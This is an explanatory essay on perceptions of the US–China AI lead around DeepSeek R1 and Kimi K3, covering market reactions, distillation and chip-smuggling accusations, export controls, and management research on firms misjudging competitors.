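Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is happening. Such talk makes other countries look like enemies, discourages cooperation and gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. It can also start the race it describes, which would bring further dangers, including conflict and a winner with too much power. They urged researchers to present AI as a shared undertaking instead.

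By 2025, many American companies and politicians spoke of a race with China to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject that year in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that there was little evidence of such an effort by the Chinese government, and that Americans used the story of a race to justify moving fast and avoiding regulation. Chan's testimony supports the first claim. Schmidt's objection to the 2023 pause is an example of the second, as is the view The Harvard Crimson attributes to Senator Ted Cruz, that any killer robot should be American rather than Chinese.

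The usual reply is that the competition exists whatever people call it. China said in 2017 that it wanted to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its army buys AI, and its companies compete with American ones for customers. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, since it thinks "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it also describes 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" in which policymakers could "lock in" a lead, which still sounds much like a race.

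The reply doesn't answer the criticism, because most competitions aren't races. Two countries can compete in cars for decades without either believing that building a certain car first will bring global dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics would need to show that being first in AI brings an advantage that coming second can't, and that Beijing is trying to gain it. The evidence for such an advantage is mostly theoretical so far, and the evidence that Beijing is seeking it is weak. But his argument could become outdated if Chinese leaders hear often enough that Washington means to lock in its dominance and decide to race in response.

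### What public statements reveal about private belief

A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is within six months of the frontier, and a chip seller says that it is. If the seller would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the official should raise the probability only to 53%. If the claim came instead from someone who would make it 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the official should raise the probability to 86%.

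A change of mind is usually more informative than a fixed position. Schmidt's estimate of the lead fell from years to almost nothing between May and November 2024. New models explain the drop better than his investments, which stayed much the same. Admitting the error also somewhat damaged his credibility, which makes it more likely that he believed the new estimate. But he also told the same Harvard forum that America invested too little, and a frightening rival helped his argument.

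Actions that cost money or carry legal risk are harder to fake than statements. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. Buyers would not pay for smuggled hardware on that scale if they believed the controls were futile, as Chinese state media suggest. American technology companies' spending plans show that they expect compute to pay off, although some of that spending may come from fear of one another rather than of China.

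## Two surprises from China: DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American officials had meant the 2022 export controls to stop China well short of that level. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that the phone revealed a gap in Washington's knowledge of Chinese manufacturing. The analysis firm TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, but officials had been drafting the changes before the phone appeared.

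### What Americans believed before R1

According to *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025), Americans thought at the start of 2025 that they were two years ahead of their Chinese rivals in AI. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* attributes this confidence partly to computing power, which American companies could afford in huge amounts and export controls were supposed to deny to China. But Eric Schmidt had concluded two months earlier that China was level or very close.

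Anyone who followed DeepSeek had reason to doubt a two-year lead. The company had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the export controls. In November 2024 it let the public try an early version of R1, and in December it published V3, the model it built R1 from, with a detailed technical report. Fist told Congress that all this research was public and that DeepSeek's impact still "caught Washington off guard". He blamed a lack of government staff with the experience to judge a foreign lab's work before it made headlines.

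DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to use, and its free chatbot soon topped the app rankings. Around the same time, three other Chinese labs announced models that they said could match o1. CSIS suspects that the Chinese government coordinated the releases, but Goodrich says that DeepSeek had no strong ties to the government and that the date may have been a coincidence. Several labs may also have published at once because the Lunar New Year was approaching.

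Goodrich thought afterward that the American lead was more like three to six months, and Fist put it at about eight. They were comparing different models. Fist compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted from when Anthropic had reportedly finished training it. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. By either estimate, the United States was still ahead, but by much less than two years.

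### A week of calm, then a panic

The Western media took nearly a week to notice R1. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Froman (2025) explains in *DeepSeek* that investors feared Nvidia and the American AI industry were overvalued if a Chinese start-up could match Silicon Valley using mostly weaker chips. Little new information about R1 had appeared since its release, apart from the chatbot's rise in the rankings, so investors seem to have reacted mainly to one another and to the headlines.

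The number that alarmed people most was the $5.6 million that V3 had supposedly cost. DeepSeek's technical report calculates this from about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As the report says, the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Many people also misquoted it as the cost of R1. Goodrich cites outside estimates closer to $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included. Commentators were comparing the cost of one successful run with the entire budgets of American companies.

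In a fairer comparison, Fist estimates in a footnote that V3's chip costs were about a tenth of those for equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. That is still a big saving, but some of it would have come anyway, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly as methods improve.

Investors also had to assume that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. When a model needs a tenth of the computing power, demand falls only if developers do less than ten times as much training. CSIS expected demand to grow, citing Jevons' paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Share prices partly recovered within days. Microsoft and Meta kept to their spending plans, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Investors who sold on January 27 because they expected demand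 to collapse were wrong. These events don't prove that efficiency raised demand, though, since companies had other reasons to buy chips.

### Opposite lessons about export controls

R1 quickly became evidence in an existing argument about export controls. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Froman quotes, divided the participants into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had secretly used more advanced chips than it could admit, so the controls still mattered. The hypers thought it had either got around the controls or learned to manage with fewer chips, so the controls were a mistake.

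DeepSeek's chip purchases don't fit either account very well. According to Goodrich, it already owned more than 10,000 Nvidia chips when the first controls took effect in October 2022. For another year it could legally buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits. R1 was therefore mostly a test of an early version of the controls, with a loophole that Washington had closed 15 months before the release. It couldn't show whether the later, stricter version would work. Goodrich thinks closing the loophole sooner would have made R1 slower and harder to train.

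US chip export policy tightened and then loosened over the following year. Lawmakers from both parties called for a ban on the H20, the best chip Nvidia could still sell to China without a license. The Trump administration began requiring a license for it in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licenses, and by January 2026 it was allowing sales of the much stronger H200. Any lasting effect of R1 on chip policy is hard to see in that sequence. R1 also did not prompt the $500 billion Stargate data center project, which OpenAI and its partners announced on January 21, 2025, when hardly anyone in Washington was talking about DeepSeek.

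A clearer result was that the government got better at testing Chinese models. Fist complained that Washington's first reaction had relied on DeepSeek's own account of its models' abilities, and he proposed a team of experts inside the Commerce Department. CAISI, the department's testing center, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1. His testimony may not have been the reason, but the gap he described had narrowed by the time Kimi K3 appeared in 2026.

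### Was R1 a "Sputnik moment"?

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the crash, and the phrase spread quickly. Fist considers it rhetorically powerful but technically misleading. The Soviet Union was the first to put a satellite in orbit and used its own technology, whereas DeepSeek followed an American company, trained on American chips and built on American research, then gave its model away. CSIS adds that AI advances through a long series of releases, so no single launch can settle who is ahead.

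These are good objections, but the comparison with Sputnik holds in one respect, because both times people inferred too much from a real achievement. After Sputnik in 1957, Americans inferred a Soviet missile force that didn't exist. In January 2025, investors inferred from a good model that AI could be built cheaply enough to make most of Nvidia's chips unnecessary.

Some people who did not call R1 a Sputnik moment still used the phrase, mainly to argue for more spending. CSIS warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could become a Sputnik moment unless Washington invested more in AI infrastructure, encouraged open-source development and revised its export controls. Goodrich thought it too early to decide whether R1 was one, but said a Sputnik moment would be good if it led America to strengthen its own research.

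### The cushion before Kimi K3

By July 2026 few Americans still talked of a two-year lead. Axios reported that AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind. Gordon (2026) writes in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic didn't expect a Chinese lab to approach the best American models for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested that it might happen by the first quarter of 2027.

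There were signs before Kimi K3 too. In March the American company Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent ran on an earlier Kimi model. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The food delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. In the week of Kimi K3's launch, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were all Chinese.

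Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. It cost $15 per million tokens of output (a token is often a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the model had been available for only hours and that early test results might exaggerate how well it did real work.

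Other claims were bolder. Axios soon declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese descriptions of K3 were more modest. Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, and the Beijing government, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), called K3 close to the world's leading closed models.

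Later tests supported the modest version. K3 led in building web pages but was far behind in hard mathematics and hacking. Epoch AI's index put it about five months behind, in line with the existing trend for Chinese models. Amodei's forecast was therefore too cautious about coding, but K3's results didn't refute it for hacking, the skill that worried Anthropic most in its own Mythos models.

### How much of the market's fall was K3?

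On Friday, July 17, the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4%, the S&P 500 fell 1% and Nvidia fell 2.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). By then, the main index of American chip stocks was 20% below its recent peak. Many reports linked the losses to K3.

The Nasdaq had fallen slightly more on Thursday, by 1.47%, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) put that day's fall in chip stocks at 4.3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributed Thursday's decline to other news, mainly reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Some traders may already have heard about K3 that day, but a model announced on Thursday can't have caused most of a slump that had already taken a fifth off chip stocks. There was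 also bad news on Friday about Netflix and SpaceX, unrelated to Chinese AI.

K3's clearest effect was in Asia. Shares in Z.ai, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, fell almost 30% in Hong Kong. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, and the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite reporting a large rise in profit. Headlines about China overtaking America tended to obscure the fact that a Chinese company had the largest of these losses.

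Investors may also have learned from R1. They had sold Nvidia in January 2025 on the theory that efficient models would need fewer chips, and then watched spending on chips rise. K3 gave that theory even less support because it is so large. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, said it runs well only on racks of Nvidia's newest chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising. But Steve Hou of Silicon Data told Ji and Pedone that a second shock could do more damage because companies had built so much more since the first.

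That didn't happen in the following months. The S&P 500 reached a record on October 6, less than 12 weeks after K3's launch. It then fell more than 10% by November 20, but *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) links that decline to high valuations, heavy spending and election victories by opponents of data center construction. Another drop on December 4 followed reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

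### Sacks and the case against regulation

The day after the launch, David Sacks, who was advising the White House on technology, called K3's results "concerning" and said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* notes that he had been recommending the same policy for years. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

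K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. American labs weren't subject to the approval system he opposed, so it can't have slowed them. The episode shows that delays could hurt America more than people had assumed, if its lead in some skills is only weeks long. But Sacks would also have to show how long an approval would take, and that other countries would adopt Chinese models in the meantime. Supporters of safety tests could reply that the length of the lead matters less than what the models can do, since a model that helps attackers break into networks is dangerous whichever country is ahead.

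### Accusations of copying and smuggling

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, gave a different explanation for K3. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote in a post quoted by Reuters (Acharya and Chiacu, 2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation "a heist". Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Washington bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

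Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers were used to build K3. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) cites researchers who called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

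Moonshot didn't answer reporters' requests for comment that week, but its employee Randy Xian mocked the accusation on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Four days later, China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked evidence, that American companies distill Chinese models too, and that China would defend its interests if Washington imposed sanctions.

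The timing argument is weak because Moonshot could have had access to Fable at least a month before K3's launch. Anthropic first released Fable in June, then temporarily withdrew it because of the government's restrictions. Florian Brand of Prime Intellect told Ji and Pedone that distillation is a small part of the training process. A few weeks would be far too short to train K3 from scratch, but might be enough for a late stage that refines how the model answers. Xian's reply therefore rules out only that K3 was trained from scratch using Fable, which Kratsios hadn't claimed, and it doesn't address the chips.

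Other clues are just as ambiguous. An earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, which could come from distillation or from the many Claude conversations on the public internet. Weinbach's remark about what K3 needs to run suggests that Moonshot had a strong reason to want GB300 chips, but doesn't prove that it got them.

If both accusations are true, K3 is better evidence of how poorly Washington enforces its restrictions than of what Chinese labs can do with restricted hardware. The accusations also let an official accept K3's results and still believe that America leads, since a lab that depends on copying must be behind the lab it copies. Beliefs about the gap did gradually move back toward earlier estimates. In the week of the launch, Sacks himself said that America would win if it kept to Trump's policies. In October Jake Sullivan, by then out of government, put the lead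 at about six months, within the range that had reassured Washington before K3.

### What policy came afterward

In the week of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes a new distinction, under which the administration would support open-weight models and ordinary distillation, which many American companies use, but treat large-scale distillation through fake accounts or other evasion as theft.

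The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory on September 8. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory gave far more detail than Kratsios had in July. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it listed which models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests.

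CyberScoop quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The volume of distilled data alone doesn't establish this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of output from American models would have been less than 1% of the total. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal late in training. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American output and comparing the results, which only the Chinese labs could do for their own models.

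Next, a rule that took effect on November 19 required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It covers data centers abroad, which had let Chinese labs use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

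Less frequent releases would widen the backward-looking gap even if Moonshot's models were just as close to the frontier at release, because the gap grows between releases. If Moonshot were the only Chinese lab at the frontier, going from a release every six months to one every 12 would add three months to the average gap. Releases from other Chinese labs would offset some of that increase, unless the rule slowed them too.

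Most of these policies had begun before K3. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of large-scale distillation early in 2026. In April the State Department ordered its diplomats to draw attention to the practice, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar accusation from the White House. Officials had also been examining how Chinese companies got chips through overseas subsidiaries, and a May memo restated the ban on selling them Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

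| Issue | Before Kimi K3 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Company disclosures; State Department cable and White House accusation in April | Kratsios names K3 in July; advisory names six companies in September |
| Chips abroad | Officials examine a loophole; memo in May restates the Blackwell ban | Kratsios alleges GB300 use in July; license rule takes effect in November |
| Blacklisting | Administration considers adding Chinese labs to the Entity List | Bessent makes the threat public in July |
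| Approval of American models | Anthropic proposes power to block unsafe releases in June | Sacks cites K3 against approvals in July |

K3 probably made some of these steps faster or easier to defend, but the order of events can't show by how much. An official who had been drafting a chip rule since spring, for example, would have finished it eventually without K3. The public distinction between open models and covert distillation looks most like a response to K3, since Kratsios drew it within a week of the launch, in the post that accused Moonshot. Chip diversion was still an issue in December. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it on December 3, the day before the share price fall, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

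### Did anyone change their mind?

Most prominent people interpreted the surprises as support for the strategy they already favored. Sacks used the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI in 2025 to argue against strict export controls, and K3 in 2026 to argue against safety approvals. Supporters of the controls concluded from R1 that America should keep them and from K3 that it should enforce them better. Huang, whose company wants to sell to China, thought the right response to K3 was to embrace Chinese AI (Stan, 2026, *White House*). China's commerce ministry saw proof of the value of Chinese self-reliance.

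Keeping the same strategy after a surprise can be reasonable. Someone who expected a model about as good as K3 in the summer of 2026 learned little from it and had no reason to change course. It is more suspicious when people say that an event has changed everything and then recommend exactly what they recommended before. Sacks comes close to this, because he treated K3 as a warning that America might lose and offered the same remedy as before. Anyone in his position can be tested by asking what they would have said if K3 had been a failure. If they would have said that it proved America's light regulation right, then neither result could have counted against their view.

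R1 did lead some companies to change course. Eleven days after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, but within a month of R1's release Baidu announced that it would open its main model. Both companies were losing users or attention to a free competitor, which gave them a reason to change their minds that advisers and commentators seldom have.

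This evidence is skewed toward people who didn't change their minds. Reporters call people with well-known opinions, who tend to repeat them. An analyst at an intelligence agency who cut an estimate from two years to six months would leave no public record.

### How long the alarm lasted

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Common American belief beforehand | Two years ahead | Six to 12 months ahead |
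| Estimates of the lead afterward | Three to eight months | Weeks to about five months |
| From release to market alarm | Seven days | One day |
| Nvidia's fall that day | 17% | 2.2% |
| First published US government tests | After eight months | After one week |

Investors calmed down quickly both times. Officials stayed worried for longer, partly because hearings and rules take months to prepare. Fist testified at a congressional hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, and the chip rule of November 2026 came four months after K3.

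R1 changed beliefs about the gap more permanently than K3 did. Claims of a two-year lead became rare after January 2025, and most later estimates were in months. K3 briefly pushed some estimates down to weeks, but by autumn they were back at six months or more. The beliefs that R1 overturned were far from what the evidence supported. By the time K3 arrived, public measurements were common, and a joint British and American test of its hacking skills appeared within a week, before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. People could check whether the lead had vanished much more easily than in January 2025.

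## How AI companies and other firms misjudge their rivals

Management researchers began studying how companies misread their competitors decades before anyone asked who leads in AI. They can compare what executives believed about a market with what customers later bought. Their findings help explain what happened at Google and OpenAI, although neither company has given outsiders as much access to its records as the firms in the best older studies did.

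### Ignoring what rivals will do

In *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, Zajac and Bazerman (1991) argued that managers have blind spots about competitors' decisions that depend on what someone else knows or does. They used earlier research on individual judgment, rather than new data, to explain why industries build too much capacity, new businesses fail and companies overpay for acquisitions.

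Suppose five chemical companies each see that demand has grown enough for one new plant. Each expects a new plant to be profitable, and it would be if the other four hadn't drawn the same conclusion from the same figures. The players in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment made a similar mistake when too many of them entered a small market.

Bazerman had studied overpayment in an earlier experiment with William Samuelson. Participants bid for a company whose value to its owners was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. It was worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners knew the value, and they accepted any bid that at least matched it. Most participants bid between $50 and $75 a share, since the company was worth an average of $50 to its owners and $75 to the buyer. But owners accept a bid of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so companies sold at that price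 are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. Any accepted bid above zero and up to $100 loses the buyer a quarter of the price on average.

The participants knew the rules but didn't consider what the owners' acceptance would tell them. An AI lab could make the same mistake by scheduling a model for June to beat a rival's September release, without considering that the rival may hear of the plan and launch in May. *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field* (Ng, Westgren and Sonka, 2009) traces such blind spots to overconfidence, which in its model gives managers a self-centered view of competition. Both articles propose explanations without testing them. Overcapacity, for example, can also result from an unexpected fall in demand.

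### Polaroid had the camera

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, responded to digital photography. Polaroid saw the change coming. It formed a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital imaging made up more than 40% of its research spending, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on the study. By 1993 Polaroid had a working prototype of a megapixel camera for consumers, arguably the first, Gavetti recalls in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*.

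The prototype didn't fit the way Polaroid made money. The company sold cameras at or below cost and earned its profits from film. Senior managers believed the photography business worked this way, and a digital camera uses no film. They overruled the imaging group, which had to work instead on a digital X-ray machine that flopped. Polaroid's first digital camera went on sale only in 1996, for about $3,000 to $5,000, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

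Polaroid's managers could have described their technical position accurately, but they misjudged what it was worth and which product would make money from it. Testing the prototype would not have corrected either mistake. An AI company that leads on every benchmark could misjudge its position in the same way if its customers pay for something the benchmarks don't cover.

The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, though, and a change of belief might not have saved Polaroid. Its film profits were going to disappear whatever it did, and phones later destroyed most of the market for cheap digital cameras. Similarly, Kodak went bankrupt in 2012 even though one of its engineers had built the first digital camera in 1975, as Imperial College London notes, and it was a leading American seller of digital cameras in the mid-2000s. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova,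 2023) questions the standard account that Kodak failed because it underestimated technological change and invested too little. A company can judge its rivals correctly and still fail if the new business earns much less than the old one.

### Why followers may innovate more

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) tested statistically whether leaders usually respond slowly, which case studies can't show. He found that among makers of computer disk drives, firms trailing the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunity, trouble raising money, and firms entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or many newcomers were entering, conditions in which he expected firms to pay less attention to particular rivals.

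Complacency is one possible explanation, but even a well-informed leader may have less to gain from innovating than a follower, as the economist Jennifer Reinganum showed in theory. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year from its current drive and would earn $130 million from a better one. The better drive adds only $30 million because it replaces the leader's own sales, an effect economists call cannibalization. A follower with no sales to lose would gain the full $130 million.

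Igami, an economist at Yale, used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate how much cannibalization delayed innovation by established firms. These firms had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to innovate first, but they innovated later. He found that cannibalization could explain at least 51% of the delay. Much of what looks like complacency in a leader may therefore be a reasonable choice.

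That choice still depends on what the leader believes about its rivals. If a follower is about to sell the better drive, the leader will lose most of its $100 million anyway, so waiting protects very little. A leader that thinks it has three years before that happens, when it has only one, will wait too long even if the rest of its calculation is right.

### Measuring overconfidence from share options

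Researchers can't observe an executive's beliefs directly, so many infer them from how the executive handles share options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Malmendier and Tate (2015) explain in *Behavioral CEOs* that a chief executive's pay, reputation and savings already depend heavily on one company, so a cautious executive should cash in valuable options early and invest the money elsewhere. An executive who keeps them is betting that the shares will rise further.

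Options typically last ten years, and executives can almost always use all of them after four. Malmendier and Tate call a chief executive overconfident if he or she ever kept an option into its last year when the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price, for example $140 or more for an option to buy at $100. They calculated this threshold for an executive who moderately dislikes risk and holds 67% of his or her wealth in company stock.

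*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists reasons other than overconfidence for an executive to keep a stock option. The executive may want to defer tax, have hedged the risk in another way, know that the shares are undervalued, or be following the board's rules. Malmendier and Tate considered private information and other explanations but concluded that these didn't account for their results.

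Kaplan and colleagues checked the options measure of overconfidence against personality assessments. A consulting firm had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs for about four hours each, and 67 of them later ran public companies. The measure classed nine of the 67 as overconfident. Those nine had scored lower on general ability, listening and openness to criticism, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. But nine is a very small sample, and the interviewers had not rated overconfidence itself.

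The measure is also imprecise. Malmendier and Tate calculated it from two databases that should have agreed, but the correlation between the results was only 0.56. In both databases, about 40% of chief executives were classified as overconfident, compared with about 20% in data from 1980 to 1994. Companies granted far more options in the later period, so executives had more chances to keep one too long.

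A bigger limitation for judging AI companies is that the measure gives little evidence of how executives think their companies compare with rivals. An executive may keep options because she expects her company to beat its competitors or because she expects the whole industry to boom. Only the first belief could be overplacement, the error of ranking oneself too high. The head of an AI company might keep every share and still think a competitor has the better model.

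### Overconfident executives innovate more

In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2010) followed 290 large American firms and their 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994. They counted each firm's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in this weighted count. Such executives also spent about 15% more on research and development, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*, and were more likely to take their firms in new technological directions.

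The effect was larger in more competitive industries. Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model in which executives innovate to prove their talent. Outsiders give an executive a 50% chance of being talented, while an overconfident executive might put it at 75%. Suppose talented executives succeed with 80% of their innovations, while untalented executives succeed with 64% in an industry with little competition and 16% in a fiercely competitive one. The overconfident executive would then expect a 76% chance of success rather than 72% in the less competitive industry, but 64% rather than 48% in the more competitive one. In a contest as fierce as frontier AI, executives' confidence in their own talent could therefore strongly influence what a company attempts.

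Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found a similar pattern between 1993 and 2003, but only in innovative industries. Firms with overconfident chief executives got more patents and citations, even with the same research spending. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that these firms' share prices were more volatile, but that overconfidence wasn't associated with lower sales, returns on assets or market value.

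Some of this could be reverse causation. Malmendier and Tate point out that the main database for those years didn't list individual options, so researchers had to estimate the average value of an executive's options, which rises with the share price. If a company's research is going well and its shares rise, its chief executive may look overconfident unless researchers control carefully for share returns. Hirshleifer and colleagues also used a measure based on press coverage, but journalists may call executives confident because their companies are succeeding. Galasso and Simcoe's evidence is somewhat stronger because they found no unusual trend in a firm's innovation before an overconfident executive took over. A board could still have hired a bold executive because it had already decided to change direction.

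Overconfidence also has drawbacks. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite evidence that investors react worse to acquisitions by overconfident executives. In their original study of corporate investment, Malmendier and Tate found that how much these executives invested depended more on how much cash the company had, especially in firms that relied on selling shares. Overconfident executives tend to think that outside investors undervalue the company, so they spend freely when it has its own money and hold back when it doesn't.

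Whether a company benefits from an overconfident CEO may depend on its board. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, found that overconfidence was most strongly linked to breakthrough innovations at firms whose boards had both expertise and power. Among firms with overconfident CEOs, those whose boards had power but little expertise produced fewer breakthroughs than those whose boards had little of either. An AI company's directors may therefore need enough technical knowledge to tell a bold plan from a mistaken one, as well as the authority to say no.

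### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google was widely considered the world leader in AI research in 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it owned DeepMind. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and within weeks Google had declared a "code red". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the company's search business.

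Google already had the technology when ChatGPT launched. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that the product still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. The company seems to have judged its chatbot by the standard users expected of Google, without foreseeing how many would happily use a flawed one from another company. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. Google could not have measured that demand in a laboratory, though it might have done so with a small public trial.

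Pichai gave this explanation after Google had recovered, and it makes the delay look prudent. Another possible reason is that a chatbot that answers questions directly could replace the search results pages that carry Google's ads. Either reason would have led to the same delay, so distinguishing them would require Google's internal records. Pichai's explanation has some support from what happened after Google rushed out its AI products. Its Gemini model generated historically inaccurate images, and its AI summaries in Search included advice to eat glue and rocks.

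Google reassigned staff quickly but took much longer to regain its position. It opened its Bard chatbot to the public in March 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April and released the first Gemini model in December. Gemini 3, the model that alarmed OpenAI, came out almost three years after ChatGPT. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July 2026 that Google should have won the AI race with its early advantage. Google had the research but lacked the evidence about what the public wanted that OpenAI got by releasing a product.

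### Meta's high score

Meta's problem in 2025 came partly from the measure it chose to advertise. When it released Llama 4 in April, it cited a high Arena ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta published ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Within three months, Meta had agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and had put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for this unit and for Thinking Machines, a start-up.

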